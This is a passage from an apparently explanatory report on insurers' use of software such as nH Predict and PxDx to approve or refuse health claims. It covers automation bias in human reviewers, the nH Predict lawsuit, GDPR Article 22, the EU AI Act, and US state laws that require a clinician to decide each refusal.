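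The ninefold rise in refusals for skilled nursing has drawn attention because naviHealth took over much of this work during the period. But it is hard to attribute the whole increase to naviHealth's nH Predict tool. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care, where refusals also rose sharply and made up about 40 percent of the additional refusals between 2019 and 2022. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its refusal rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS had the highest refusal rate for skilled nursing throughout.

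The starting date is also disputed. The Senate report treats 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of the work in July 2019. If so, the 2019 figure already includes half a year of naviHealth's involvement. Most importantly, the table covers requests for admission, so it cannot show whether nH Predict ended stays too early, which is the main complaint about it.

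UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they did before. A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided on admissions.

Minutes from another UnitedHealthcare project give more direct evidence about reviewers. In 2021 the company tested a model that could automatically approve a request or send it to staff, but could not refuse it. Reviews in the tests were faster, and more requests were refused. According to the minutes, refusals rose because of evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

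The worked example raised this possibility, that reviewers become more likely to refuse the claims software leaves for them. The model may have helped staff catch the kinds of requests they had wrongly approved before, or staff may have become harsher and refused eligible patients too. To find out, UnitedHealthcare would have needed independent doctors to examine the additional refusals without knowing about the model. The minutes quoted in the Senate report mention validation but don't describe how it was done.

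Refusals can also rise without any known change in software. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. Before the last part of that rise, Humana trained more than 120 reviewers with materials that stressed the high cost of these hospitals. Part of the increase was probably a return to normal after the pandemic, since the rate had been 57.3 percent in 2019. In a June 2020 exercise, seven Humana reviewers considered the same patient, and four voted to refuse while three voted to approve. Training that makes reviewers slightly stricter could easily lead to a refusal in a case that close.

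### What each mistake costs an insurer

The worked example set the threshold for automatic approval by weighing wrongful denials against wrongful grants. An insurer that cares only about money would set it higher, because a wrongful denial harms the patient but saves the insurer the cost of care. If the insurer ignores the harm to the patient, *D* is zero and the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.89. If it also counts the savings, and each wrongful denial saves as much as a wrongful grant costs, *D* is −1 and the threshold reaches 1, so the insurer would approve no claims automatically. Real insurers also have to consider the law, appeals and the risk of losing customers, but they have a financial incentive to approve fewer claims automatically.

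CVS's internal estimates show how much more an insurer can save by refusing requests than by automating approvals. In October 2022 the company estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 requests for hospital and other inpatient stays would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each, and that 225,000 refusals had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. The estimate does not separate correct refusals from wrongful ones.

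CVS had also compared two settings for a model that could approve inpatient stays automatically. One maximised savings, and the other approved more requests. The company tested them on nearly half a million requests from Medicare Advantage members:

| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise savings | 1.5% | Gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximise automatic approvals | 2.1% | Loss of more than $400,000 |

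A "mistake" here meant an automatic approval that CVS staff thought the company should have refused. CVS therefore treated its staff's judgments as correct and counted only mistakes that cost it money. The test could not show whether the more generous setting had approved eligible people whom staff would have refused. Under the savings setting, CVS found a mistake rate of 5.2 percent for post-acute admissions and 0.5 percent for acute ones. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2 percent of post-acute admissions, compared with 12.2 percent for Medicare Advantage overall.

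CVS first used the model for real decisions in 2023, and only for skilled nursing. It told the investigators that it had kept trying to approve more cases automatically. That may be true, but CVS also considered requiring prior authorization for fewer treatments, which would have spared many patients the wait. It gave this lower priority because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

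CVS's targets for staff create another risk. In 2022 a senior employee proposed a goal based on how often staff referred requests to doctors. The Senate report says the manager's reply implied that CVS would judge the effort partly by how often those doctors refused. CVS wanted fewer unnecessary referrals, which is reasonable because doctors' time is expensive. But doctors have a reason to refuse a request if approving it makes the referral look like a mistake.

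All three companies told the investigators that their automation could only approve requests, and that a person had to review the rest. The Senate report accepts that this may be "true as a technical matter" but concludes that insurers may pressure reviewers to follow the software. At CVS, reviewers could see the software's recommendations in the file. The company said it had not directed them to read or rely on the recommendations. It could have hidden the recommendations, as New Zealand's accident insurer does with its scores.

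### The nH Predict lawsuit

Families and patients sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023 on behalf of people whose care it had allegedly cut off using nH Predict. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

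In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke its promise if software made them. The company calls the allegations unfounded, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

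The case has therefore become a test of what counts as a doctor's decision. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved (*Order*, 2026). The company doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code or data. This division is sensible because the code would show how the tool makes predictions but not how much pressure staff were under to follow them.

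The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In May 2026 it gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. In September it moved one deadline for experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the others, so the trial may come later.

### Whether people correct machines

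Policies that require human oversight assume that people will notice when software is wrong. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that these policies can also cause harm, because officials may adopt faulty software believing that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

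A later experiment with doctors supports his concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with help from what they were told was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience helped, but even the experts followed many wrong suggestions. These radiologists could see the scans, whereas a doctor signing PxDx denials did not see the patient's records.

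In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). The experiment with civil servants took place soon after a national scandal over wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them more wary of algorithms. If the result also holds in insurance, a nurse's note recommending refusal might influence a doctor as much as a computer's score, and hiding only the score may not be enough to keep the doctor's judgment independent.

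Colorado's adjudicators, by contrast, edited most of their AI tool's drafts, but they had no backlog to clear. The difference suggests that whether people correct software depends a great deal on the task and working conditions, and insurers control many of those conditions.

### What a real review requires

A doctor needs enough time to read the file and consider the patient's circumstances. No single minimum time suits every claim, since a doctor can reject a duplicate bill in seconds but may need half an hour to decide whether a stroke patient can safely go home. An insurer could measure how long a careful review of each type of claim takes and hire enough doctors. If it can't afford careful reviews of claims for cheap tests, it can pay those claims without review, as Cigna once did.

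The doctor also needs the full file, including evidence the software didn't use. In the UMR case, the file would have included the patient's symptoms on arrival, not just the final diagnosis. If the file is incomplete, the doctor should be able to phone the hospital and keep the case open in the meantime, so that a claim isn't denied because a document is missing.

Doctors must be free to disagree with the software without a manager's approval, which Michigan's consultants had proposed requiring in fraud cases. Refusing a claim should take at least as much work as approving it. Insurers should not set targets for refusals or for matching a predicted length of stay, or rank doctors by how many cases they close. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who receives such a scorecard knows that the company is measuring speed, even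 if it sets no explicit quota.

A doctor who signs a denial should record which documents they read and why this patient does not qualify. "Not medically necessary" could fit almost any refusal. It would be more useful to write, for example, that the patient can walk 50 metres unaided and needs therapy only twice a week, so she can receive it at home. Her own doctor could then reply that she lives alone and can't climb the stairs.

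### How to detect nominal review

Regulators can look for signs that these conditions are missing, although each measure can mislead on its own:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per refusal | Doctors spend seconds on cases that need judgment | A doctor can leave a file open without reading it |
| Records opened | Doctors refuse without opening the medical notes | Opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it |
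| Referred requests that doctors approve | Almost none, month after month | The software may refer only very weak requests |
| Test cases with known answers | Doctors refuse valid requests that software has marked for refusal | Doctors may recognise the test cases |
| Refusals overturned on appeal | Most appeals succeed | The patients who appeal are not typical |
| Random refusals re-examined | Independent doctors reverse many of them | The second doctor may know about the first decision and defer to it |

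Time per refusal is the easiest of these to collect, and it was enough to expose PxDx. It works best for detecting extreme cases. If an insurer's average rose from 1.2 seconds to four minutes, patients would probably be better off, but a regulator still wouldn't know whether the decisions were right. The regulator should also look at the whole distribution, because a few long reviews can raise the average and hide thousands of very short ones.

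Overturn rates are harder to interpret. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that about 90 percent of those appeals succeeded. On those figures, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals and usually two reversals, which would not show whether the other 998 refusals were correct. The widely quoted claim that the tool has a "90 percent error rate" rests on the assumption that patients who appealed were typical of everyone refused.

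Figures for all of Medicare Advantage leave almost as much uncertainty about how many refusals were wrong. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12 percent of those refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80 percent of those appealed. So insurers reversed about 10 percent of all refusals, and nobody re-examined the 88 percent that patients did not appeal. If all the unappealed refusals were correct, about 10 percent of all refusals were wrong, and if none were correct, about 98 percent were wrong. The true share is surely between those two figures, but it can't be worked out from appeals alone.

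People who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, or a doctor willing to help, which pushes the overturn rate above the true error rate. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, since the patient may have sent new evidence. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid an independent review, because losing there can lower a plan's public quality rating.

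An insurer could lower its overturn rate, and so look more accurate than it is, without fixing most of its wrongful refusals. In late 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases that patients were likely to appeal, so that the company could decide them correctly sooner. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 300 of them wrongly. Patients appeal 100 refusals and win 80. The insurer then trains a model that identifies 70 of those 80 before patients appeal, and approves them. Patients now appeal 30 refusals and win 10, so the overturn rate falls from 80 to 33 percent. But 230 people still receive wrongful refusals, and almost none of them appeal.

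A regulator could avoid this problem by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. With 400 cases, it could estimate the share of wrongful refusals to within about five percentage points. The sample should cover each type of care separately, because an overall rate can hide a change in one type. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, while its overall rate remained low. The Senate report recommended that Medicare collect data on refusals by type of care and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply.

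### The insurers' pledge of 2025

In June 2025, dozens of health insurers made voluntary promises about prior authorization. They said they would require it for fewer treatments and, from January 2026, honour existing approvals for 90 days when patients change plans during treatment. By 2027, they intend to issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals immediately when the request includes all the necessary medical documents. They also said that medical professionals would continue to review every refusal made on clinical grounds.

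These promises describe one-sided automation. Faster approvals would help many patients, but the 80 percent target covers only requests that insurers approve. An insurer that received 10,000 complete requests would meet it if it approved 4,000 immediately, approved 1,000 later and refused the rest. An insurer that refused only 500 could report the same 80 percent. To judge the pledge, patients and regulators would also need to know what share of requests were refused and how long people waited when they didn't get an immediate answer.

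The promise on refusals is even weaker, because the insurers said they already did what it describes. It sets no minimum standard for the review. A medical director signed each PxDx refusal, so Cigna could have claimed to meet such a promise while its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim. The promise would protect patients better if it required doctors to read the records and give reasons specific to the patient.

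### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 it began testing wider use of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers treatments the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, electrical nerve stimulators and some operations for knee arthritis. Private companies review the requests using AI and other software.

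Under the pilot's rules, software may help approve a request, but only a qualified clinician may refuse one. Doctors and hospitals can resubmit a refused request. They can also skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so they risk not being paid for work they have already done.

The government pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when their reviews prevent unnecessary care, and adjusts the payment for the quality of their work. Suppose a company's share is 10 percent and a doctor requests a $20,000 nerve stimulator. The company could earn $2,000 if it refuses and the patient never has the treatment, but it earns nothing if it approves the request. The pilot puts a clinician in charge of refusals, but that clinician works for the company, which has a direct financial interest in the result.

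The adjustment for quality could offset this if the penalties were large enough and a regulator checked refusals that nobody appealed. Paying a fixed fee for each review, whatever the outcome, would be simpler. The companies would then have an incentive to rush, but the government could detect that by measuring review times and re-examining a random sample of decisions.

Medicare could test whether the pilot works by comparing the six states with similar ones outside the pilot. For each group, Medicare could count how many patients gave up on treatment, how long the others waited, and how many refusals independent doctors would reverse. It should also check the approvals, since the main argument for the pilot is that Medicare was paying for useless or even harmful treatments.

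## Laws that require a person for a refusal

In their 2025 pledge, insurers promised that a medical professional would review clinical refusals, but they set no standard for the review. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tried to turn similar promises into law. What these laws require depends largely on a few words, such as "solely" and "independent". A doctor who signs refusals in seconds would comply with some of these laws and break others.

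### Europe's exception for granted requests

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive distinguished between granting and refusing a request. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by computer if those decisions significantly affected them and rested on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. An exception for contracts allowed a company to let a computer grant a customer's request. If the computer refused the request, the company needed suitable safeguards, such as a way for the customer to put their point of view.

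Under the directive, software could accept an applicant for home insurance in 1999 without any further safeguard, but it could reject him only if he had some way to respond. The directive did not require a person to make the refusal.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and dropped its distinction between approvals and refusals. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

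The article's text does not distinguish welcome decisions from unwelcome ones, so an insurer needs an exception to approve claims automatically, just as it does to refuse them. Lawyers can still argue that the article was meant only for unwelcome decisions. An insurer that qualifies for the contract exception may also refuse claims automatically and offer review by a person afterwards, which is two-sided automation. A public agency may do the same if a statute allows it and provides safeguards.

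Germany kept a version of the old rule for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act lets software decide an insurance claim if it grants the person's request. For example, a driver might claim against the insurer of the man who hit her car. She has no contract with that insurer, so the GDPR's contract exception doesn't clearly apply, but section 37 still lets the insurer pay her claim automatically. If the software would pay only part of the claim, it hasn't granted her request, and the insurer needs a different exception or a person to decide.

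Section 37 protects customers less when an insurer applies binding fee schedules for medical treatment. Software may then refuse all or part of a bill, as long as the insurer tells the customer that they can ask for a person and contest the result. The case for human refusals is weakest when the answer depends on arithmetic, and applying a fee schedule takes little judgment.

### When a score counts as the decision

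Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by adding a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the details secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

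The Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also worried that if calculating the score didn't count as a decision, the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it, and the bank wouldn't be able to.

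The ruling concerned two separate companies, and it didn't specify how closely the refusals have to follow the score. But the same reasoning should apply inside a single insurer or agency. If a bad score from the software leads staff to refuse nearly everyone who gets one, the software has in effect made the decision, even if a person signs the letter.

An agency that hides the scores from its staff, as New Zealand's accident insurer does, is in a much better position, because staff can't draw strongly on a number they don't see. They still know that the software didn't approve the claim, but a high refusal rate alone wouldn't prove that they relied on that knowledge. A claimant would need evidence of what the reviewer read and how they reached the decision.

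*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after the company's software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. The company hadn't heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

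Those two conditions, information and authority, would work well for benefits too. Michigan's fraud investigators lacked the information when they relied on averaged wages. An examiner who needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, as Michigan's consultants proposed, would have lacked the authority. Uber had to show that its review was real, which also matters because a driver could hardly have proved otherwise.

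### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presents as a way to simplify the rules and save companies money. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

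Member states resisted part of this. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early draft by the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, because it dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council's April 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, explains that the compromise keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the compromise also loosens the test for contracts in a recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law.

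At present, a company that relies on the contract exception must show that automation is necessary. If a person could do the job just as well, that counts against the company. Under the May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a person could also make it. A company with several equally effective automated methods should still choose the least intrusive.

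The change would matter a great deal to private insurers but very little to public agencies, which don't usually award benefits under a contract. An insurer can nearly always employ someone to refuse claims, so it currently has trouble arguing that it needs software to refuse them. The change would remove that obstacle. Customers could still ask for a person after a refusal, but many never challenge one.

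Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the Commission's proposals to four past disputes over workers' data. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case against the drivers whose accounts it closed, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them.

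They were also concerned about access to evidence. Six other Uber drivers had used the GDPR to obtain data on how the company's systems affected their work. The Commission's proposal could let a company resist such a request if the person wanted the data for another purpose, such as an employment dispute. The Council's narrower May draft requires the company to show abusive intent. One of its examples is a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An insurer might try to use that phrase against a customer who asks how long a reviewer spent on her file. Without such records, a claimant has little chance of proving that a review was nominal.

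EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the current Article 22 remains in force.

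### The AI Act and public benefits

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The EU adopted changes to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The changes postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les*. The earlier date applies to benefit systems.

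An agency will then have to keep the system's logs, assess its likely effect on people's rights before using it, and tell claimants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. The agency must assign trained staff with real authority to oversee the system, and the developer must design it so that the staff can override it and guard against automation bias. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

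None of these duties requires a person to make each refusal. The Act applies the same duties to software that only approves claims. This makes it harder for an agency to neglect its approvals, but the agency's duties are no lighter if its staff decide the refusals.

The Act covers AI and excludes programs that simply carry out rules written by people. Michigan's fraud system, which averaged wages and followed fixed logic trees, might therefore have fallen outside it. Article 22, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

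### Medicare Advantage and California

In the United States, the most detailed rules on automated refusals concern health insurance. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a federal rule for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, that took effect in January 2024. Insurers may use AI to help make coverage decisions, but they must base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of each specific individual". A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal based on medical necessity.

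The rule prohibits an insurer from ending a patient's nursing care only because similar patients went home after 17 days. It doesn't clearly prohibit the insurer from using that prediction to decide when to review the patient's case, which is how UnitedHealth described its use of nH Predict. The refusal rates that Senate investigators collected stop in 2022, so they can't show whether the rule has helped. In November 2024 the government proposed also requiring insurers to provide services equitably whether a human or a machine was involved, but it left this out of the final rule in April 2025.

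Medicaid's rules are vaguer. When a private insurer manages someone's Medicaid, only "an individual" with appropriate expertise may decide to refuse care, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The regulations don't specify how far that individual may rely on AI.

States have also passed laws, including California's SB 1120 in 2024, which bars insurers from relying solely on AI, algorithms or similar tools to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other provider who is competent in the clinical issues may make the final decision. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment, so it would also apply when an insurer refuses to pay for a test the patient has already had.

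Most insurers appear to treat approvals and refusals differently already. The Kansas researchers cite a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. Among those selling individual major medical cover, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and only 12 percent to deny them. The insurers reported this themselves, and a company whose software prepares refusals for a doctor to sign might not have counted itself in the 12 percent.

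### How the state laws differ

At least four states passed laws on the subject in 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more passed by July 2026. The table compares ten laws. It draws on the Kansas researchers' account, the text of Colorado's law, and two law-firm summaries, one in The National Law Review (*Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026) and one published by Mondaq. "Downgrading" means approving less or cheaper care than the doctor asked for. "Downcoding" means paying for a cheaper service than the one on the bill.

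| Law | Passed or in force | Condition for a refusal | Other decisions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | In force January 2025 | A competent licensed provider decides | Delays, changes to care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Passed 2025 | AI is not the sole basis | Delays, changes to care |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Passed 2025 | A provider reviews it independently | None |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Passed March 2026 | (Covers downcoding) | A person reads the medical record before downcoding |
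| Washington SB 5395 | In force June 2026 | A licensed professional reviews specified information | None |
| Iowa HF 2635 | In force July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides | Delays, downgrades |
| Alabama SB 63 | In force October 2026 | A licensed professional decides | All determinations |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | In force January 2027 | A licensed professional reviews and approves it | None |
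| Georgia SB 444 | In force January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review | None |
| Utah SB 319 | In force January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment | None |

Texas also passed a law in 2025, SB 815, but accounts of it differ. According to the Kansas researchers, insurers there may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, which might rule out automatic approvals. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on automated refusals without human oversight.

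Colorado's law comes closest to stating the rule that approvals may be automated but refusals need a person. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* expressly allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals" but requires a licensed professional to review refusals. One of its sponsors, Sheila Lieder, made the same distinction in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*.

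However, the law is loosely drafted. The clause on approvals begins "notwithstanding subsection (3)", the subsection that contains the law's requirements on individual data, discrimination and audit logs. Since the clause covers any assistance with reviews, an insurer could argue that nearly all its software is exempt. A court would probably reject this argument because the requirements would then apply to almost nothing.

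### Whether a signature is enough

The weakest clauses only prohibit using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Suppose an insurer in Nebraska copied Cigna's PxDx system, in which doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds signing each refusal prepared by software. The insurer could argue that each refusal rested on both the software's output and a doctor's approval. A patient could reply that the software was the only basis because the doctor signed without reading anything. The SCHUFA ruling supports that kind of argument in Europe, but it doesn't bind American courts. The patient would also have to find out how long the doctor had spent on the case.

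Requiring a clinician to decide may achieve little more than requiring a person to. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but a qualified doctor can still sign a refusal without reading the claim. California's requirement that the reviewer be competent in the specific clinical issues helps somewhat, because it is harder to meet when one person signs refusals in bulk. One Cigna medical director signed 121,000 in two months, and an insurer might struggle to show that one person was competent to judge all of them.

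Colorado requires "human review and approval of the denial," which implies that the software has already produced a refusal. The person is therefore reviewing a recommended refusal, with the risk of automation bias. This professional must be competent and must check the plan's terms of coverage. The software has to consider the patient's clinical history, but the law doesn't expressly require the professional to open the records. Georgia requires a clinical peer to participate in the review and forbids AI from superseding the peer's judgment. This protects a doctor who disagrees with the software but doesn't stop a doctor from always agreeing with it.

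Washington's law is much harder to satisfy with a quick signature, because it requires the reviewer to consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Indiana requires a person to review the medical record before an insurer downcodes a claim on grounds of medical necessity, but that person doesn't have to be a clinician.

Refusing small claims may still be profitable even if the law requires a doctor to read each file. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, five minutes of reading costs about $17, whereas Cigna expected to save $135 each time it refused a particular nerve test. An insurer that obeyed Washington's law would need many more doctors than Cigna used, but hiring them might still be worthwhile.

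Utah and Arizona require independent judgment. Utah's law also prohibits relying solely on "recommendations from any other source", which would include a nurse's note as well as a computer's output. That is sensible because people in the Dutch experiments followed human advice as readily as an algorithm's. But independence is difficult to prove, because a doctor who agrees with the software may have reached the same conclusion alone. Two similar bills in Pennsylvania would make independence easier to check by requiring the provider to document their assessment. The legislature tabled the House version in May 2026.

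Clauses on delays and downgrades extend a law to more decisions but don't require a more thorough review. Iowa's law, for example, prohibits software from cutting twenty physiotherapy sessions to ten on its own, and requires a written explanation for downgrades as well as denials.

Limits on delays are harder to apply to one-sided automation. Every request the software doesn't approve has to wait for a person, and the software alone causes that wait. Read literally, a ban on AI as the sole basis for a delay could prohibit ordinary referrals. A court would more likely take "delay" to mean a decision to put off care. A legislature could avoid the doubt by setting a deadline for reviewing referred requests.

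A state could easily combine the strongest parts of these laws: Washington's list of what a reviewer must consider, Utah's requirement of independent judgment and Iowa's coverage of downgrades. It could also require the insurer to prove that a review took place, as the Dutch court did with Uber.

### Proposals to review every decision

Descriptions of Oklahoma's HB 3675 differ on whether it would have required a person for approvals as well as denials. According to Mondaq, a "qualified human professional" would have had to review each determination before AI could make a final decision, though the professional could have relied entirely on the AI's output. But the bill's official description mentions only adverse determinations, and Metriarch's *Failed to Progress*, a list of Oklahoma bills, summarises it as a limit on AI-driven denials. The bill may therefore have been a more ordinary one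 that required a person only for denials.

Oklahoma's HB 3675 appears to have failed. FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026) shows that the Oklahoma House withdrew the bill from two committees and sent it to a third on 11 February 2026, and it lists no later action. Metriarch includes it among the bills that did not progress from committee, although The National Law Review still called it pending in July. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the only exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

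Mondaq reports that Florida's HB 527, which died in committee in March, would have banned decisions to pay or deny a claim based solely on AI. Alabama did pass a broadly worded law, SB 63, which requires a licensed professional to make "determinations". If that includes approvals, insurers there can't let AI grant a request by itself.

In the worked example, requiring a person for every approval would add 560 wrongful denials and prevent 135 wrongful grants, if reviewers' error rates stayed the same. It could also make reviews of refusals worse, because doctors who have to sign thousands of obvious approvals have less time for difficult cases.

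### Refusals that the laws don't reach

Almost all the state laws concern medical necessity. KFF points out that they don't necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as those for care that the plan excludes. Suppose a plan excludes cosmetic surgery, and software rejects a claim for removing a growth because it classes the operation as cosmetic. Whether the operation was cosmetic depends on whether the growth was painful or might have been cancerous, which a clinician should judge. But the insurer might say that it was only applying the contract.

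Colorado's law deals with this fairly well because it covers refusals based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. Even in Colorado, software could probably refuse a claim because a form arrived late. Medicaid's experience with unreturned paperwork suggests that such refusals can affect a great many eligible people.

Laws that mention only AI may also not cover simpler software. An insurer could argue that PxDx, which only checks bills against a list, isn't AI. Indiana's law avoids this problem by covering any automated process, system or tool, and Illinois's law refers to an "algorithmic automated process".

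The largest gap in these laws concerns self-insured plans, in which an employer pays for its workers' healthcare itself and hires an insurer only to process the claims. Many large employers have such plans, which cover most workers who get health cover from an employer. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally exempts these plans from state insurance law, and KFF thinks it would probably also override state AI laws on claims review.

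Suppose two neighbours in Seattle need the same back operation, and the same company handles their claims. One works for a small firm that buys ordinary insurance, so by law a clinician in Washington must consider her history before refusing the claim. The other works for a large private company that insures itself, so he probably can't rely on that law. Their insurance cards may carry the same logo, and he may not know that his rights are different.

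ERISA entitles a worker whose claim is denied to a "full and fair" review, and federal law lets the worker appeal to a reviewer outside the plan. But the Department of Labor hasn't explained what "full and fair" means when a plan uses AI. Its case against UMR over bulk refusals ended in a settlement, without a court ruling that would answer the question. Employers must also act in workers' interests and monitor the companies they hire, but KFF notes that workers have not yet successfully sued employers for failing to do so with health plans.

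State laws may not help people in Medicare Advantage much. The judge in the nH Predict case dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and an insurer would probably make the same argument against a state AI law. These patients therefore depend largely on the federal rule and on how strictly Medicare enforces it.

### Who checks the reviewers

Several states let officials inspect the software. Texas's insurance commissioner may audit an insurer's automated decision system at any time, and Colorado requires the system to keep audit logs. Alabama requires insurers to certify that they review their AI tools periodically. These checks could reveal a badly designed model, but they wouldn't necessarily show whether doctors read the files. A useful law would also require insurers to record when a reviewer opened each document and how long the reviewer took to decide.

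Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization refusals that were aided by AI. That would expose an insurer that used AI to prepare every refusal, but it is less informative when AI only approves requests. Suppose an insurer's AI approves 7,000 of 10,000 requests and refers the other 3,000 to doctors without a recommendation, and the doctors refuse 2,000 of them. The insurer could report that AI aided none of the refusals, even if the doctors were harsher because they knew the software hadn't approved those requests.

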